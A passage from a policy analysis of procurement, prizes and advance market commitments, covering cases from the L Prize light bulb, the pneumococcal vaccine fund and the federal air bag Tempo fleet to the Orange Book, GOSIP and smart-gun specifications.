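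Philips submitted 2,000 bulbs in late 2009 and won in August 2011. No other company entered, although General Electric and Lighting Science Group had announced plans to, according to LEDs Magazine's *Philips wins L Prize for 60W-replacement LED lamps*. Architect's *The L Prize Process* asked whether requiring 2,000 samples had shut out everyone except large manufacturers.

The bulb gave slightly more light than a 60-watt bulb while using less than 10 watts. The Department of Energy kept 31 of the bulbs burning for more than 50,000 hours. None failed, and on average they still gave 93 percent of their original light, according to the department's *L Prize Competition Drives Technology Innovation, Energy Savings*.

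It was also too expensive. The department had encouraged a price of $22 in the first year, including utility rebates, falling to $8 in the third, according to a Washington Post report quoted in TheBlaze's *Will You Celebrate Earth Day by Forking Over 60* (2012). When the bulb went on sale in April 2012, Philips priced it at $60 and discounted it to $50 for consumers, CBS News' *Introducing the $60, 20-year light bulb* reported. By then, Home Depot was selling other LED replacements for the 60-watt bulb, including one made by Philips, for about $25, according to The Washington Post's *Government-subsidized green light bulb carries costly price tag* (2012).

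*L Prize* (Ledbetter 2014), a review by the PNNL manager who ran the project, describes what went wrong. The law required 900 lumens, more than buyers wanted to pay for at the time. The utilities offered no larger incentive for the winning bulb than for any other bulb with an Energy Star label. Federal agencies had little reason to buy it because they had already replaced most of their incandescent bulbs with compact fluorescent ones. The tests took 18 months, during which competitors caught up.

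A payment per bulb might have lowered the price. The $10 million would have provided $40 for each of the first 250,000 bulbs, enough to cut the price from $60 to $20 if Philips and the shops had passed on the full amount. Instead, Philips received the money before the bulb went on sale, and the department then had no way to influence the price.

The other two categories produced no winners. The department suspended the spotlight contest in June 2014 after receiving no entries in 11 months. Products on the market were far short of the efficiency target, which the department had no power to lower, according to EdisonReport's *DOE Suspends L Prize PAR38 Competition* (2014). The department never opened the third category.

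The L Prize may still have sped up the technology. In 2009 a typical LED bulb gave 200 to 400 lumens, and by early 2013, 17 products gave more than 900. A Philips executive said the contest had moved the company's work on LED bulbs forward by three to five years. But Philips had won the $10 million prize, so its executive was not a neutral source, and rivals that won nothing were selling adequate bulbs at half the price. The department also credits the winning technology with $51.3 million of energy savings in two years, but that figure covers a whole family of Philips products, some of which the company would surely have developed without a prize.

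### Buyers who wanted the product themselves

The American utilities wanted manufacturers to make efficient refrigerators but were not going to own any themselves. Sweden used a more direct method, called technology procurement, which involved the buyers. From about 1990 a government agency, NUTEK, brought together large buyers of appliances, chiefly housing companies that equipped thousands of flats. The buyers agreed on a specification, manufacturers competed to meet it, and the winner received a first order and some public money. Electrolux won the contest for a combined refrigerator and freezer and received a guaranteed order for about 500 units. Later contests covered washing machines and dryers for shared laundry rooms in apartment buildings.

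At a margin of $60 each, an order for 500 refrigerators would bring in $30,000, which cannot pay for much development. The order was useful to a manufacturer mostly because the people who would buy thousands more refrigerators over the following years had written down what they wanted. The method also avoided Whirlpool's difficulty with dealers and shoppers, since a housing company chooses one model for many kitchens and can deal with the manufacturer directly.

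The New York Power Authority tried something similar in 1995, when it sought efficient small refrigerators for New York City's public housing. It planned to order 20,000 a year, and other housing authorities could buy on the same terms. Its first request set efficiency targets that became stricter each year for four years. Four manufacturers were interested, but none would commit to the third and fourth years. Congress was then moving to limit new appliance standards, and several manufacturers did not want to invest in meeting later targets that might never apply to the rest of the market.

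The authority cut the request to two years and received three bids. General Electric won the first year's order, but only Maytag offered a refrigerator that met the second year's target, 30 percent better than the 1993 standard. Maytag had sold few small refrigerators before and had not yet redesigned its products to remove CFCs, so it could remove them and improve efficiency in the same redesign. According to Suozzo and Nadel, some observers thought Maytag's low bid had already led other makers of small refrigerators to compete on efficiency.

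### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The largest advance market commitment before the Covid-19 pandemic was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and kills many young children in poor countries. In 2007 Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Gavi, the international alliance that helps poor countries buy vaccines, launched the scheme in 2009.

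The target was 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply a share of that amount for ten years was entitled to the same share of the $1.5 billion fund. It received $7 a dose, including a $3.50 top-up from the fund, until its share of the fund ran out. After that, it had to keep supplying vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose, known as the tail price, which Gavi and the receiving countries paid.

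In 2010 GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year. Each promise was 15 percent of the target, so each company could earn $225 million from the fund. That would pay for the top-up on about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million each company would supply over ten years. Each company would receive an average of about $4.25 a dose. Both companies later promised more, and the Serum Institute of India joined in 2020 with a third vaccine.

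Gavi guaranteed orders for only part of the promised supply in the first three years, and after that sales depended on how many countries asked for the vaccine. Demand was strong, and at first some countries had to wait for supplies. In *Advance Market Commitments*, a review of the first ten years, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) report that the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. At three doses a child, that is about 450 million doses.

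### Did the donors speed up supply or overpay?

The vaccines saved lives, but the commitment may not have been the cause. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine was on sale in the United States from 2000. European regulators approved GlaxoSmithKline's new one in 2009, before the company had signed a contract with Gavi, and approved Pfizer's within a year. The sociologist Donald Light argued that much of the money would therefore go to extra profits on products the companies had already developed for rich countries. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, campaigned for a price of $5 for the three doses a child needs, which cost $10.50 at the tail price.

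Kremer, Levin and Snyder reply that the donors deliberately chose a vaccine that was nearly ready. The aim was to get companies to build enough capacity to supply poor countries, which might otherwise have waited many years for the vaccine. As evidence, they compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the one against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, which came into use at about the same time without such a commitment. In the countries Gavi supports, use of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the rest of the world about five years faster than use of the rotavirus vaccine did. They acknowledge that this comparison cannot prove what would have happened without the fund.

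The comparison is helpful but imperfect. The World Health Organization recommended the pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries in 2007 and the rotavirus vaccine for all countries only in 2009, so the pneumococcal vaccine had a head start unrelated to the fund. Gavi also subsidised both vaccines, and its ordinary support might have been enough to persuade companies to expand.

Whether the donors overpaid depends on production costs, which the companies kept secret. The Serum Institute's price of $2 a dose suggests that $3.50 left room for profit, though a manufacturer that starts ten years later in India may have lower costs. Even if the price was too high, the money could have been well spent. If the fund was responsible for saving only a tenth of the 700,000 lives, its full $1.5 billion would come to about $21,000 per life, not counting the ordinary price of the doses. The critics are probably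 right that the commitment did little for research, but it probably did make some of the supply available sooner, as its designers claim. A lower price might have done the same, but the donors had no good way to find out the lowest price the companies would accept.

In later theoretical work, Kremer, Levin and Snyder conclude that the best design depends on how far the product is from completion. A contract for a vaccine that already works should reward production capacity, as the pilot partly did. If the product is still distant, like the hardware some researchers have proposed for verifying how AI chips are used, the reward must also cover years of research that may fail.

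### Choices in designing a commitment

| | Refrigerator programme | L Prize (60-watt bulb) | Pneumococcal vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money offered | $30 million, including administration | $10 million | $1.5 billion |
| What earned the money | Each refrigerator sold in the utilities' areas | A bulb that passed the tests | Each dose, until the supplier's share ran out |
| Winners | One | One, the only entrant | Several suppliers |
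| Limit on price | Wholesale only | A target that did not bind | $3.50 a dose after the top-up |

A commitment needs an end date, because otherwise the sponsor may still be paying for a product after cheaper rivals have overtaken it. The refrigerator programme ran from 1994 to 1997 to coincide with a redesign that manufacturers already had to make. This timing made sense because adding efficiency to a planned redesign costs less than redesigning twice. The end date must also be late enough for companies to recover K and for testing to be completed. Ledbetter responded to the L Prize delays by cutting the evaluation from 18 months to 12 at most.

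A single winner can count on a large Q, which helps it justify a large K. But the sponsor then depends on that company's marketing, as the utilities found with Whirlpool. Several manufacturers objected to the winner-take-all rule. Lee and Conger suggest paying the maker of any product that reaches a set level of performance, but they are unsure whether companies would push the technology as far without a contest for first place. The vaccine commitment avoided some of this difficulty by giving each supplier a share of the fund in proportion to the doses it promised.

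Companies also have to believe that the money will be there. The utilities in the refrigerator program committed their money to a separate corporation before they invited bids. They also got clearance from the Justice Department's antitrust division, because companies that pool their buying power can break competition law. The World Bank agreed to pay Gavi on schedule for the vaccine even if a donor was late. Congress created a permanent fund for the L Prize that did not lapse at the end of a budget year (Justia, *2016 US Code*, 2016), though it still had to put money into the fund.

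Writing a promise's terms into law makes the promise more credible but the terms harder to correct. Congress wrote the main L Prize specifications into the statute, including the 900-lumen requirement that made the first bulb expensive and the spotlight efficiency target that nobody met. It would have done better to set the money in law and let the Department of Energy adjust the targets before each contest opened. Once a contest opens, the targets should not change, because companies will have started to invest.

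The sponsor should also decide in advance what happens when the payments stop. Whirlpool could remove its efficient components when the programme ended, and its unsubsidised model did not sell. A mandatory standard prevents companies from going back to less efficient designs. The prospect of one also makes them more willing to invest early, and the New York Power Authority found them less willing when that prospect faded. US refrigerator law comes close to a planned sequence, because it requires the Department of Energy to review its standards periodically and forbids it to weaken them. The department's *Energy Conservation Program* (2011), which tightened the refrigerator standard again, noted that products meeting the new limits were already on sale in at least some categories.

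But a sponsor should not promise to make the winning design mandatory. If only one company can make it, requiring it would give that company a monopoly, so the refrigerator law requires the Attorney General to assess how each new standard would affect competition. A safer promise is to review the standard on a fixed date and base the new limit on performance that several manufacturers have shown they can reach. If a patent would prevent other manufacturers from meeting the limit, the original contract can require the winner to license it.

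## Government as first customer: air bags and federal cars

A government can also help a safer product that already exists but hardly sells through its own purchases. US federal agencies did this twice with cars. In the 1960s they refused to buy cars without certain safety features, and in the 1980s they ordered several thousand cars with air bags when almost no American manufacturer wanted to make them.

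### Safety rules for federal cars in the 1960s

In 1956 an Alabama congressman opened hearings on car safety. According to *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978), the most significant result was a law about the government's own cars. *Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred federal agencies from buying passenger vehicles that lacked the safety devices required by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys vehicles and supplies for the government. GSA had a year to publish its standards, and manufacturers then had a year and 90 days to meet them.

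GSA issued 17 standards in June 1965 for cars of the 1967 model year. It based many of them on existing work by engineering bodies such as the Society of Automotive Engineers (GAO, *Effectiveness, Benefits, and Costs of Federal Safety Standards*, 1976). A British minister told Parliament that the list had grown to 26 features by October 1966 (Hansard, 1966).

By then the consumer advocate Ralph Nader had attacked the design of a General Motors car in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and his public fight with the company had made car safety a national issue. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966 (Weingroff 2021, *A Moment in Time*). The Act covered every new car, whoever bought it. It required the government to issue the first national standards by 31 January 1967 and to base them on "existing safety standards".

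That left less than five months, and GSA's list was ready to use. GAO described the first national standards as essentially adaptations of earlier government ones, and Bunch and Kubacki say the new safety agency generally relied on two sources, one of which was GSA. For example, the agency adopted GSA's limit on fuel leaks after a crash and added a requirement for the connections to the fuel tank. Manufacturers protested loudly against the first standards, but by October 1967 they were building most of them into their 1968 cars, according to Press's *Safety in Motoring* (1967).

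The purchasing rule therefore helped determine what the national standards contained and how soon they came. Nader and the publicity around him had more influence than the rule on the decision to regulate.

The cars did become safer. Using accident records from North Carolina and New York, GAO found 15 to 25 percent fewer deaths and serious injuries in accidents involving 1966 to 1968 models than in comparable accidents involving older cars. For 1969 and 1970 models, the reduction was 25 to 30 percent. But manufacturers built the 1966 models before GSA's standards took effect, and about 30 states already required front seat belts in new cars by then. Some of the improvement would have come without any federal rule.

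GSA soon found that it had little power as a customer. A ten-year-old legal limit kept it from paying more than $1,500 for a sedan, while mid-sized cars sold to dealers for over $1,900. In early 1968 it asked for bids on 3,177 sedans and received only one, from American Motors, instead of the usual three or four (Walberg, 1968, *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales*). The three largest manufacturers could sell the same cars to other buyers for more, which is a simpler explanation for their absence than the unannounced boycott one senator suspected.

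Once the national standards applied to every car, GSA stopped asking for more than they required. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, thought this was a mistake. Its 1970 special study, *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation*, examined how the two agencies divided the work. It recommended that GSA again set higher standards for federal cars, and that the Department of Transportation learn from those cars before tightening the rules for everyone. The government tried this with air bags more than a decade later.

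### The stalled air bag mandate

Passive restraints, such as air bags and seat belts that close by themselves, protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. In November 1970 the National Highway Safety Bureau (1970) announced that it would require them in cars built after 1 July 1973. The bureau soon became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which still sets US vehicle safety standards.

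The date slipped, partly because of a device the government required for the 1974 model year, an interlock that kept a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and many disconnected the wires. According to *The U.S. Government's Automotive Safety Program* (Rothberg, 1976), Congress abolished the requirement in 1974 and ordered public hearings before any future rule on passive restraints. General Motors offered air bags as an option on some cars between 1974 and 1976, then dropped them.

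GAO's *Passive Restraints for Automobile Occupants* (1979) describes a new mandate that would have applied to all cars built after 1 September 1983. The Reagan administration revoked it in 1981. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the revocation was "arbitrary and capricious" because the government had not considered simply requiring air bags. The court remarked that the car industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against air bags. It did not order the government to mandate them, so manufacturers still had no deadline for installing them.

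### The order for 5,000 Tempos

GSA began its own effort while the mandate was not in force. Nader says he persuaded the agency's head, Gerald Carmen, at a meeting in 1982. Carmen was a former small businessman who wanted to use the government's buying power to improve products for everyone. He was already pressing manufacturers to fit the government's cars with high-mounted brake lights and safer windshields. GSA's fleet then had 84,000 vehicles.

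GSA specified air bags for 5,000 cars of the 1985 model year. In *Government Could Become Nation's Shrewdest Consumer*, a newspaper column from early 1984, Nader reported that General Motors opposed the specification, even though it had sold air bags ten years earlier, and that Ford was willing to supply them. Ford was the only company to bid, offering its Tempo, an ordinary compact sedan, with an air bag for the driver.

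NHTSA paid for the air bags. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) put the extra cost at about $1,050 per car, or $5.3 million for the whole order. NHTSA's funding avoided the problem GSA had in 1968, when it wanted safer cars but could not pay for them.

Congress had asked GAO to review the purchase, along with a second project to fit air bags to police cars. GAO concluded that NHTSA had the legal authority to treat both as research and development and to encourage other fleet owners to order air bags. It also saw no undue competitive advantage for the company that won the order. NHTSA could therefore lawfully help create a market for air bags even though its own mandate had stalled.

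Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, welcomed the cars on 7 February 1985. In *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars* (1985), she said she hoped manufacturers would offer air bags to anyone who wanted one and that private companies would order them for their fleets. NHTSA would send investigators to every crash involving one of the cars.

The Defense Department bought 300 of the Tempos, and the insurers Travelers, Allstate, State Farm and USAA bought some for their employees. By April 1986, private customers could order a driver's air bag as an option on the Tempo and its sister model, the Mercury Topaz, according to Driver's *Saving Face* (1986). The Los Angeles Times reported in *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* that GSA ordered 1,500 more air-bag cars in 1987 under a $12 million contract.

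The police project had a somewhat different purpose, which *Driver Air Bag Police Fleet Demonstration Program* (1984) describes as showing fleet operators and the public that air bag parts existed and were available at a reasonable cost. The project's engineers designed an air bag that a garage could add to an existing patrol car, and 539 state police cars received one.

### What 112 crashes could show

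By July 1987 the two fleets had covered more than 200 million miles, and air bags had inflated in 112 crashes. Of the 112 drivers, 103 had no injury or only a minor one, six had moderate injuries and three had serious ones (Backaitis and Roberts, 1987, *Occupant Injury Patterns in Crashes with Airbag Equipped Government Sponsored Cars*). By March 1989 the count had risen to 167 crashes, still with no injury worse than serious (Roberts, 1989, *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*).

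One driver died in a Tempo that hit a logging truck at a closing speed of about 95 miles an hour. The crash destroyed the car's electrical system before the sensors could trigger the air bag. Investigators judged that no restraint could have saved the driver.

The programme had no comparison group of similar cars without air bags. Most crashes do not kill the driver in any case, and some of these drivers were also wearing seat belts. If one driver in 100 would die in such crashes without an air bag, and an air bag cut that risk in half, the chance of seeing no deaths in 112 crashes would be 57 percent with air bags and 32 percent without them. A record of no deaths would therefore be only weak evidence that the air bags had saved anyone. GAO had warned in 1984 that the fleets would not produce statistically significant data on deaths and injuries.

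The fleets gave much better evidence of whether the devices worked as designed. The air bags inflated in every frontal crash severe enough to need them, except the one with the truck. In about 315 million miles of driving, only two inflated without a crash, both in empty parked cars. A warning light in one of these cars had already indicated an electrical fault, but nobody had acted on it. The makers changed both designs afterwards.

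This was useful because manufacturers were afraid of being sued. According to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004), they worried more about lawsuits over air bags that inflated by accident, failed to inflate, or hurt someone in a moderate crash than about lawsuits over cars without air bags. Still, a rate of accidental inflation that is harmless in a small fleet can be a serious problem in a large one. At two false inflations per 315 million miles, ten million cars each driven 12,000 miles a year would have about 760 a year.

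The fleets also provided no evidence on some of the hardest cases. The cars had air bags only for the driver, so they could not show the danger to passengers, although GAO had warned in 1979 that an inflating air bag might injure people sitting out of position. They also could not show how an air bag would perform in an old car, because the government had retired almost two-thirds of the 1985 Tempos by March 1989.

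### Why air bags spread

While Ford was preparing the Tempos, the government revived the mandate. On 11 July 1984 Dole issued a rule that required passive restraints in a rising share of each manufacturer's new cars. Automatic belts met the requirement and were cheaper than air bags, but a car with an air bag counted as one and a half cars, so a company could meet the 25 percent requirement for 1988 by putting air bags in one car out of six.

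Dole also gave the industry a way to avoid the rule, which would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed suitable seat belt laws by April 1989. Several states, led by California, wrote laws that did not meet her conditions, and the rule survived.

| Model year | Share of new cars that needed a passive restraint | Air bags in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | None | 5,300 federal Tempos; Mercedes already offers air bags |
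| 1987 | 10 percent | 1,500 more federal Tempos |
| 1988 | 25 percent | Nearly 300,000 cars on US roads, most of them Mercedes |
| 1989 | 40 percent | The three Detroit companies sell just over 400,000 cars with air bags |
| 1990 | 100 percent | They sell nearly 2 million |
| 1992 | 100 percent | About half of the American and Japanese cars sold in the US |

In 1988, Chrysler announced that it would make driver's air bags standard on six models. Its chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had opposed air bags for almost twenty years. Nader credited the federal order with starting the competition that led to Chrysler's decision. In his account, Carmen's order brought Ford into the market, Ford began to sell air bags to the public, and its rivals had to follow.

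Nader had asked for the order himself, so he had a reason to think it important, and the figures only partly support him. Mercedes was selling air bags in the United States before Ford delivered any Tempos, and it sold far more of them over the next few years. The 6,800 federal Tempos were about 2 percent of the cars with air bags on the road in early 1988. Chrysler never had a federal order, but Abeles and colleagues describe it as pushing harder than Ford in the race that followed, so a carmaker evidently did not need experience with the government's cars to compete.

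The 1984 rule explains the timing better, since the big jump in sales came in the year when every new car had to have a passive restraint. Without the Supreme Court's 1983 decision, the rule might not have existed. But the rule alone doesn't explain why manufacturers chose air bags. Japanese companies faced the same requirement and mostly fitted automatic belts. In the 1990 model year, 6 percent of the cars they sold in the United States had air bags, compared with a third of American companies' cars.

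Two years later the Japanese companies had caught up, with 54 percent against 49.5 percent. No law had required the change, so competition is the most likely reason. Many drivers disliked the automatic belts, and buyers had begun to care much more about safety. In surveys from the 1980s, fewer than one in ten car buyers ranked it as the most important quality in a car, but about a third did in the 1990s. Advertising for air bags probably caused some of that increase and also benefited from it.

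Congress did not make air bags compulsory until December 1991, when it required them for the driver and front passenger in all cars built from September 1997 and all light trucks built from a year later. Abeles and colleagues consider their wide adoption almost certain by then. The law still mattered because competition might not have brought air bags to the passenger's side, to trucks, or to every manufacturer's cheaper cars. In 2004 the government estimated that air bags had saved 15,000 people since Dole's order (Automotive Fleet, 2004, *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years*).

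The federal purchase probably deserves a small share of the credit for the spread of air bags. It got an air bag into an inexpensive American car while the mandate was uncertain, and Ford might well have waited longer without the purchase. The rule and competition between manufacturers account for most of the spread after 1988.

### Green buildings in California

The United States bought its air bag fleet only once, so nobody can compare the result with similar countries that did the same or did nothing. Green building policies make a better test because many cities adopted them and many did not. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) studied 735 California cities between 2001 and 2008. Some had begun requiring new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED), a private certification scheme.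 The study tested whether private developers in cities with such a policy then used LEED more often, although the policy did not apply to them.

Cities that pass such a policy probably already have more environmentally minded residents and developers. To account for this, Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 cities that had adopted a policy with 180 that had not but had similar populations and similar shares of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a sign of local environmental preferences. The matched groups were also alike in income, education and votes on environmental ballot measures.

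Cities with a policy had about 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED for each year the policy had been in force, roughly 30 percent of the average city's total of 7.4 over the whole period. The policies added about 0.56 government buildings a year, or one for nearly every four extra private buildings. Cities with a policy also gained about 9 more local architects, contractors and other professionals with a LEED qualification a year, or 22 percent of the average total, though this estimate is less certain.

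Private registrations were also higher in 80 cities that had no policy but bordered a city that did. They exceeded those in similar cities elsewhere by 0.15 a year, or 12 percent of the average total. This effect on neighboring cities makes it less likely that the main result came from something else the policy cities were doing, such as giving green projects faster permits.

The evidence weakens when Simcoe and Toffel compare the same cities before and after a policy was adopted. The policy cities still show increases, but these are no longer statistically significant, while those in the neighbouring cities remain significant. However, professionals in the neighbouring cities were already qualifying at a faster rate before the policy began. Public discussion of the coming policy could have caused this, but so could an existing local trend.

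Simcoe and Toffel also looked at why private developers followed. If the policies had worked by making people aware of LEED, the effect should have been larger in cities with greener residents. If they had worked by making existing suppliers cheaper, it should have been larger in small cities, where there was less competition. Neither was the case. They favour the explanation that developers and professionals had been waiting for each other, and that city governments ended the wait by guaranteeing demand. Few architects would study for a LEED qualification before there were clients, and few developers would plan a LEED building before they could find qualified architects.

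This is fairly good evidence that private buyers can follow the government's lead, but conditions were favourable. Governments are unusually large customers for construction, while 5,000 Tempos were a tiny part of the car market. Certified buildings also earned 3 to 5 percent higher rents, so private developers had their own reason to follow. The study counts registrations, so it does not show how much energy the buildings saved.

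### How a first order changes what others buy

A first order most directly benefits the supplier by giving it production experience. Ford had to design an air bag it could install thousands of times on a regular production line. This experience helps the supplier most when costs fall with practice, as they did with air bags, but an order of 5,000 cars is too small for large savings. A buyer that wants a lower price has to order more or find other buyers to join it.

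A government fleet can also produce field data that private customers would not. The government knows where its cars are and can have investigators examine each crash. It could learn more by ordering some cars with the device and some without, assigning them to drivers at random, and recording every crash the same way. The Tempo programme did none of this, and its records of crashes in which air bags did not inflate were incomplete. Even a well-designed trial would have needed far more than 5,000 cars to measure an effect on deaths, but a smaller one could have measured an effect on common injuries.

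Delivery on schedule is useful evidence that a device is practical. A manufacturer can tell a regulator that a device is impractical, and the regulator often lacks the knowledge to disagree. After Ford delivered the Tempos, its competitors could still complain about the cost of air bags, but they could hardly claim that nobody could build them into an ordinary car. Whirlpool's refrigerator provided similar evidence in the talks on efficiency standards. In California, the supply of qualified architects may have reassured developers in much the same way.

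Pressure on rivals is the least certain of these effects, because a company loses little by refusing a small order. General Motors could ignore GSA's order for 5,000 cars more easily than Chrysler's advertisements to the public. A first order puts pressure on rivals mainly if the winner goes on to sell the product to ordinary customers. A government should therefore prefer a supplier that plans to do this and a product, like the Tempo, that ordinary customers already buy.

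The same influence can do harm if the government chooses badly. Simcoe and Toffel warn that once architects and suppliers have invested in one standard, a market may be stuck with it even if a better one exists. Companies may also have written the standard themselves to avoid stricter regulation. A buyer can reduce this risk by using a performance specification and reviewing it before each new order.

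## Why some purchasing rules did not change the market

A government can buy a lot from an industry and still have little effect on what the industry makes. In the 1980s and 1990s, the US government tried to use its purchases to bring into general use first secure operating systems and then a common set of network protocols. In 2016 it published a specification for police pistols that only an authorised person could fire. All three efforts fell well short of their sponsors' hopes, for different reasons.

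### The Orange Book and "C2 by '92"

In 1970 the US Air Force's airlift command wanted to handle classified missions on computers that people without security clearance also used. Experts advising the Pentagon had just concluded that no existing system could do this safely. According to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), the Defense Department spent most of the decade paying contractors to build such systems. It then planned to publish criteria, rate the products that computer companies were already selling, and count on customers to choose the highly rated ones.

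A centre within the NSA published the criteria in August 1983, in a book with an orange cover. They had seven classes.

| Class | What a system needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing; this class was for products that met no higher one |
| C1 | Users can protect their files from each other |
| C2 | Individual logins, a record of who did what, and no old data left in new files |
| B1 | Labels such as "secret" on files, with rules that users cannot override |
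| B2 and B3 | The same rules, in a system whose core experts can analyse thoroughly |
| A1 | A mathematical check that the design enforces the rules |

The biggest change came between C2 and B1. In the C classes, a file's owner decides who may read it. From B1 upwards, the system itself prevents a program from copying secret information into a file that uncleared people can read. The centre's staff thought of B1 as "training wheels" and expected companies to start at C2, add the B1 controls, and move on to the higher classes as military and commercial customers asked for them.

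Ratings were slow and hard to predict. An early draft gave IBM's security product RACF as an example of class C2, but in 1984 the evaluators put it in C1, apparently because it did not clear old data from new files. The final book contained no examples, so evaluators and companies argued over what phrases such as "named objects" meant. One entry in an online forum for these disputes defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also began to demand design documents that the book did not require for C2 products. Companies hired people to write these documents, though their own programmers did not need them.

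The centre completed only 16 ratings in its first six years. Each rating covered just one version of a product, so it could be out of date by the time it was issued. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received its C2 rating in July 1995, after the company had started selling version 3.51. The rating did not cover a computer connected to a network. Schaefer, who contributed to the book, points out in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were meant for stand-alone machines.

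In 1987 a federal committee ordered agencies that handled national security information to use systems with a C2 rating, a policy known as "C2 by '92". The policy had some success. The centre completed only six ratings in 1992, but it completed 17 in 1994, more than in its first six years combined. Most large companies had their standard operating systems rated, and Lipner writes that an agency would have found it hard to buy one without a C2 rating. So agencies ignoring the rule does not explain why it did not change the market.

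The effort failed in the higher classes, which were the reason for the scheme. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security system that year because too few customers wanted it. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then gave it to a consulting firm instead of continuing to sell it. Private companies did not want the B1 controls, and in a Navy experiment, a message system based on them proved almost unusable. The agencies that needed such systems were too small a market to pay for developing them.

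Lipner concludes that the scheme did more harm than good, and doubts that it deserves credit even for the C2 features, since companies might have added them anyway. Lipner reviewed the original book and later worked on security at Microsoft, so this is an insider's view, but the number of ratings supports it. Lipner may be too harsh in calling mandatory controls a blind alley. Android phones now limit what each program can do with SELinux, a system of such controls that came out of NSA research, although this use came decades later and served a different purpose.

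Governments continued to rate commercial products. The American centre rated only American companies' products, so other countries set up their own schemes, and some products had to be evaluated twice. In 1999 a common international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart. It kept the long documents until independent researchers showed that rated products resisted attack no better than others. Its members then turned to narrower tests of specific security features. In 2014 the American branch announced that evaluating whole operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost. The AES contest had avoided this problem by inviting outsiders to try to break the designs.

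### GOSIP and the boxes nobody opened

In the 1980s, computers from different manufacturers often could not exchange files or messages. The International Organization for Standardization was developing a set of protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) to solve this. A competing set, TCP/IP, already ran the internet, which was then mainly a research network. The US government chose OSI, and its Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP) specified which OSI protocols agencies should use. From 15 August 1990, agencies had to require these protocols when buying network products. According to NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), one aim was to encourage companies to develop OSI products. Although GOSIP was not a safety rule, it is an example of a government ordering its agencies to buy something the rest of the market had not adopted.

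The GOSIP rule was much weaker than it sounded. *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990) described its limits in the month it took effect. Vinton Cerf had helped design TCP/IP, and Kevin Mills worked at NIST. The rule covered new networks and major upgrades but not existing equipment. Agencies could also buy other protocols and use them on the same network. Agency heads could grant waivers, and NIST was not responsible for enforcing the rule.

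Waivers were probably less of a problem than the fact that agencies could comply without using the OSI software they bought. An agency head had to justify each waiver in writing and notify two congressional committees, but an agency that bought OSI software and kept using TCP/IP needed no waiver. *GOSIP & compliance* (Purvy, 2022) quotes a history according to which many network administrators did this and pointed out that the rule covered only what they bought. In *OSI*, a discussion on a mailing list about internet history, an engineer recalled hearing that one group had to order and pay for the software but did not have to open the box. Observers quoted by the trade publication Tech Monitor said that most of the OSI technology bought under the rule had stayed in its wrapping. These accounts are second-hand, but they agree.

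The administrators had good reasons. Cerf and Mills noted that TCP/IP already had many users, that few OSI products were available, and that the OSI standards for routing and network management were unfinished. An agency that switched alone would also have had to run both systems or lose contact with everyone still using TCP/IP.

In 1993 the government set up a panel of nine officials to reconsider the requirement. The panel found that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs (Federal Register, 1994). Panel member Milo Medin of NASA told internet engineers in March 1994 that the contest between protocols had really ended long before, and predicted that networks would converge through "market forces, not Government fiat" (NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides*). NIST dropped the requirement in May 1995 (*Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2*).

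The rule got agencies to buy OSI products but not to use them. Stricter enforcement might have made things worse by committing agencies to protocols that the rest of the world was abandoning. The protocols the government had passed over ended up giving it what it wanted, which was computers that could communicate with each other. Its mistake was to choose an unfinished standard before anyone had shown that it worked better than the alternative.

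### A pistol specification without an order

A "smart" gun is designed to fire only for an authorised person, identified by something such as a fingerprint, ring or wristband. Many teams have built versions since the mid-1990s, with varying success. In January 2016 President Obama asked three departments to help bring the technology into use. A White House memo suggested that the federal government, the country's largest single buyer of firearms, consider taking the lead by asking for the technology when it buys guns, according to Nextgov's *Justice Department issues 'smart gun' specs* (2016).

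The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, published the specification that November as *Baseline Specifications for Law Enforcement Service Pistols with Security Technology* (2016). The working group took most of it from recent federal pistol orders. It specified the barrel length, weight, number of rounds, and a trigger pull of 4.5 to 8 pounds. The group thought that existing pistols could meet every requirement except those for the new security device. The specification asked manufacturers to add this device, though none had yet shown that it could be reliable enough.

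Nobody promised to buy guns that met the specification, so Q was zero in the earlier formula for a guaranteed purchase. The document states that it is "not a procurement action" and that meeting it would not entitle a manufacturer to a contract. The Justice Department's *Federal Agencies Announce Baseline Specifications for Smart Gun Technology* explains that no agency had to adopt the technology, and that the specification would let governments show that demand "may exist". The specification also came out eight days after Donald Trump's election, so the officials behind it had about two months to follow it up.

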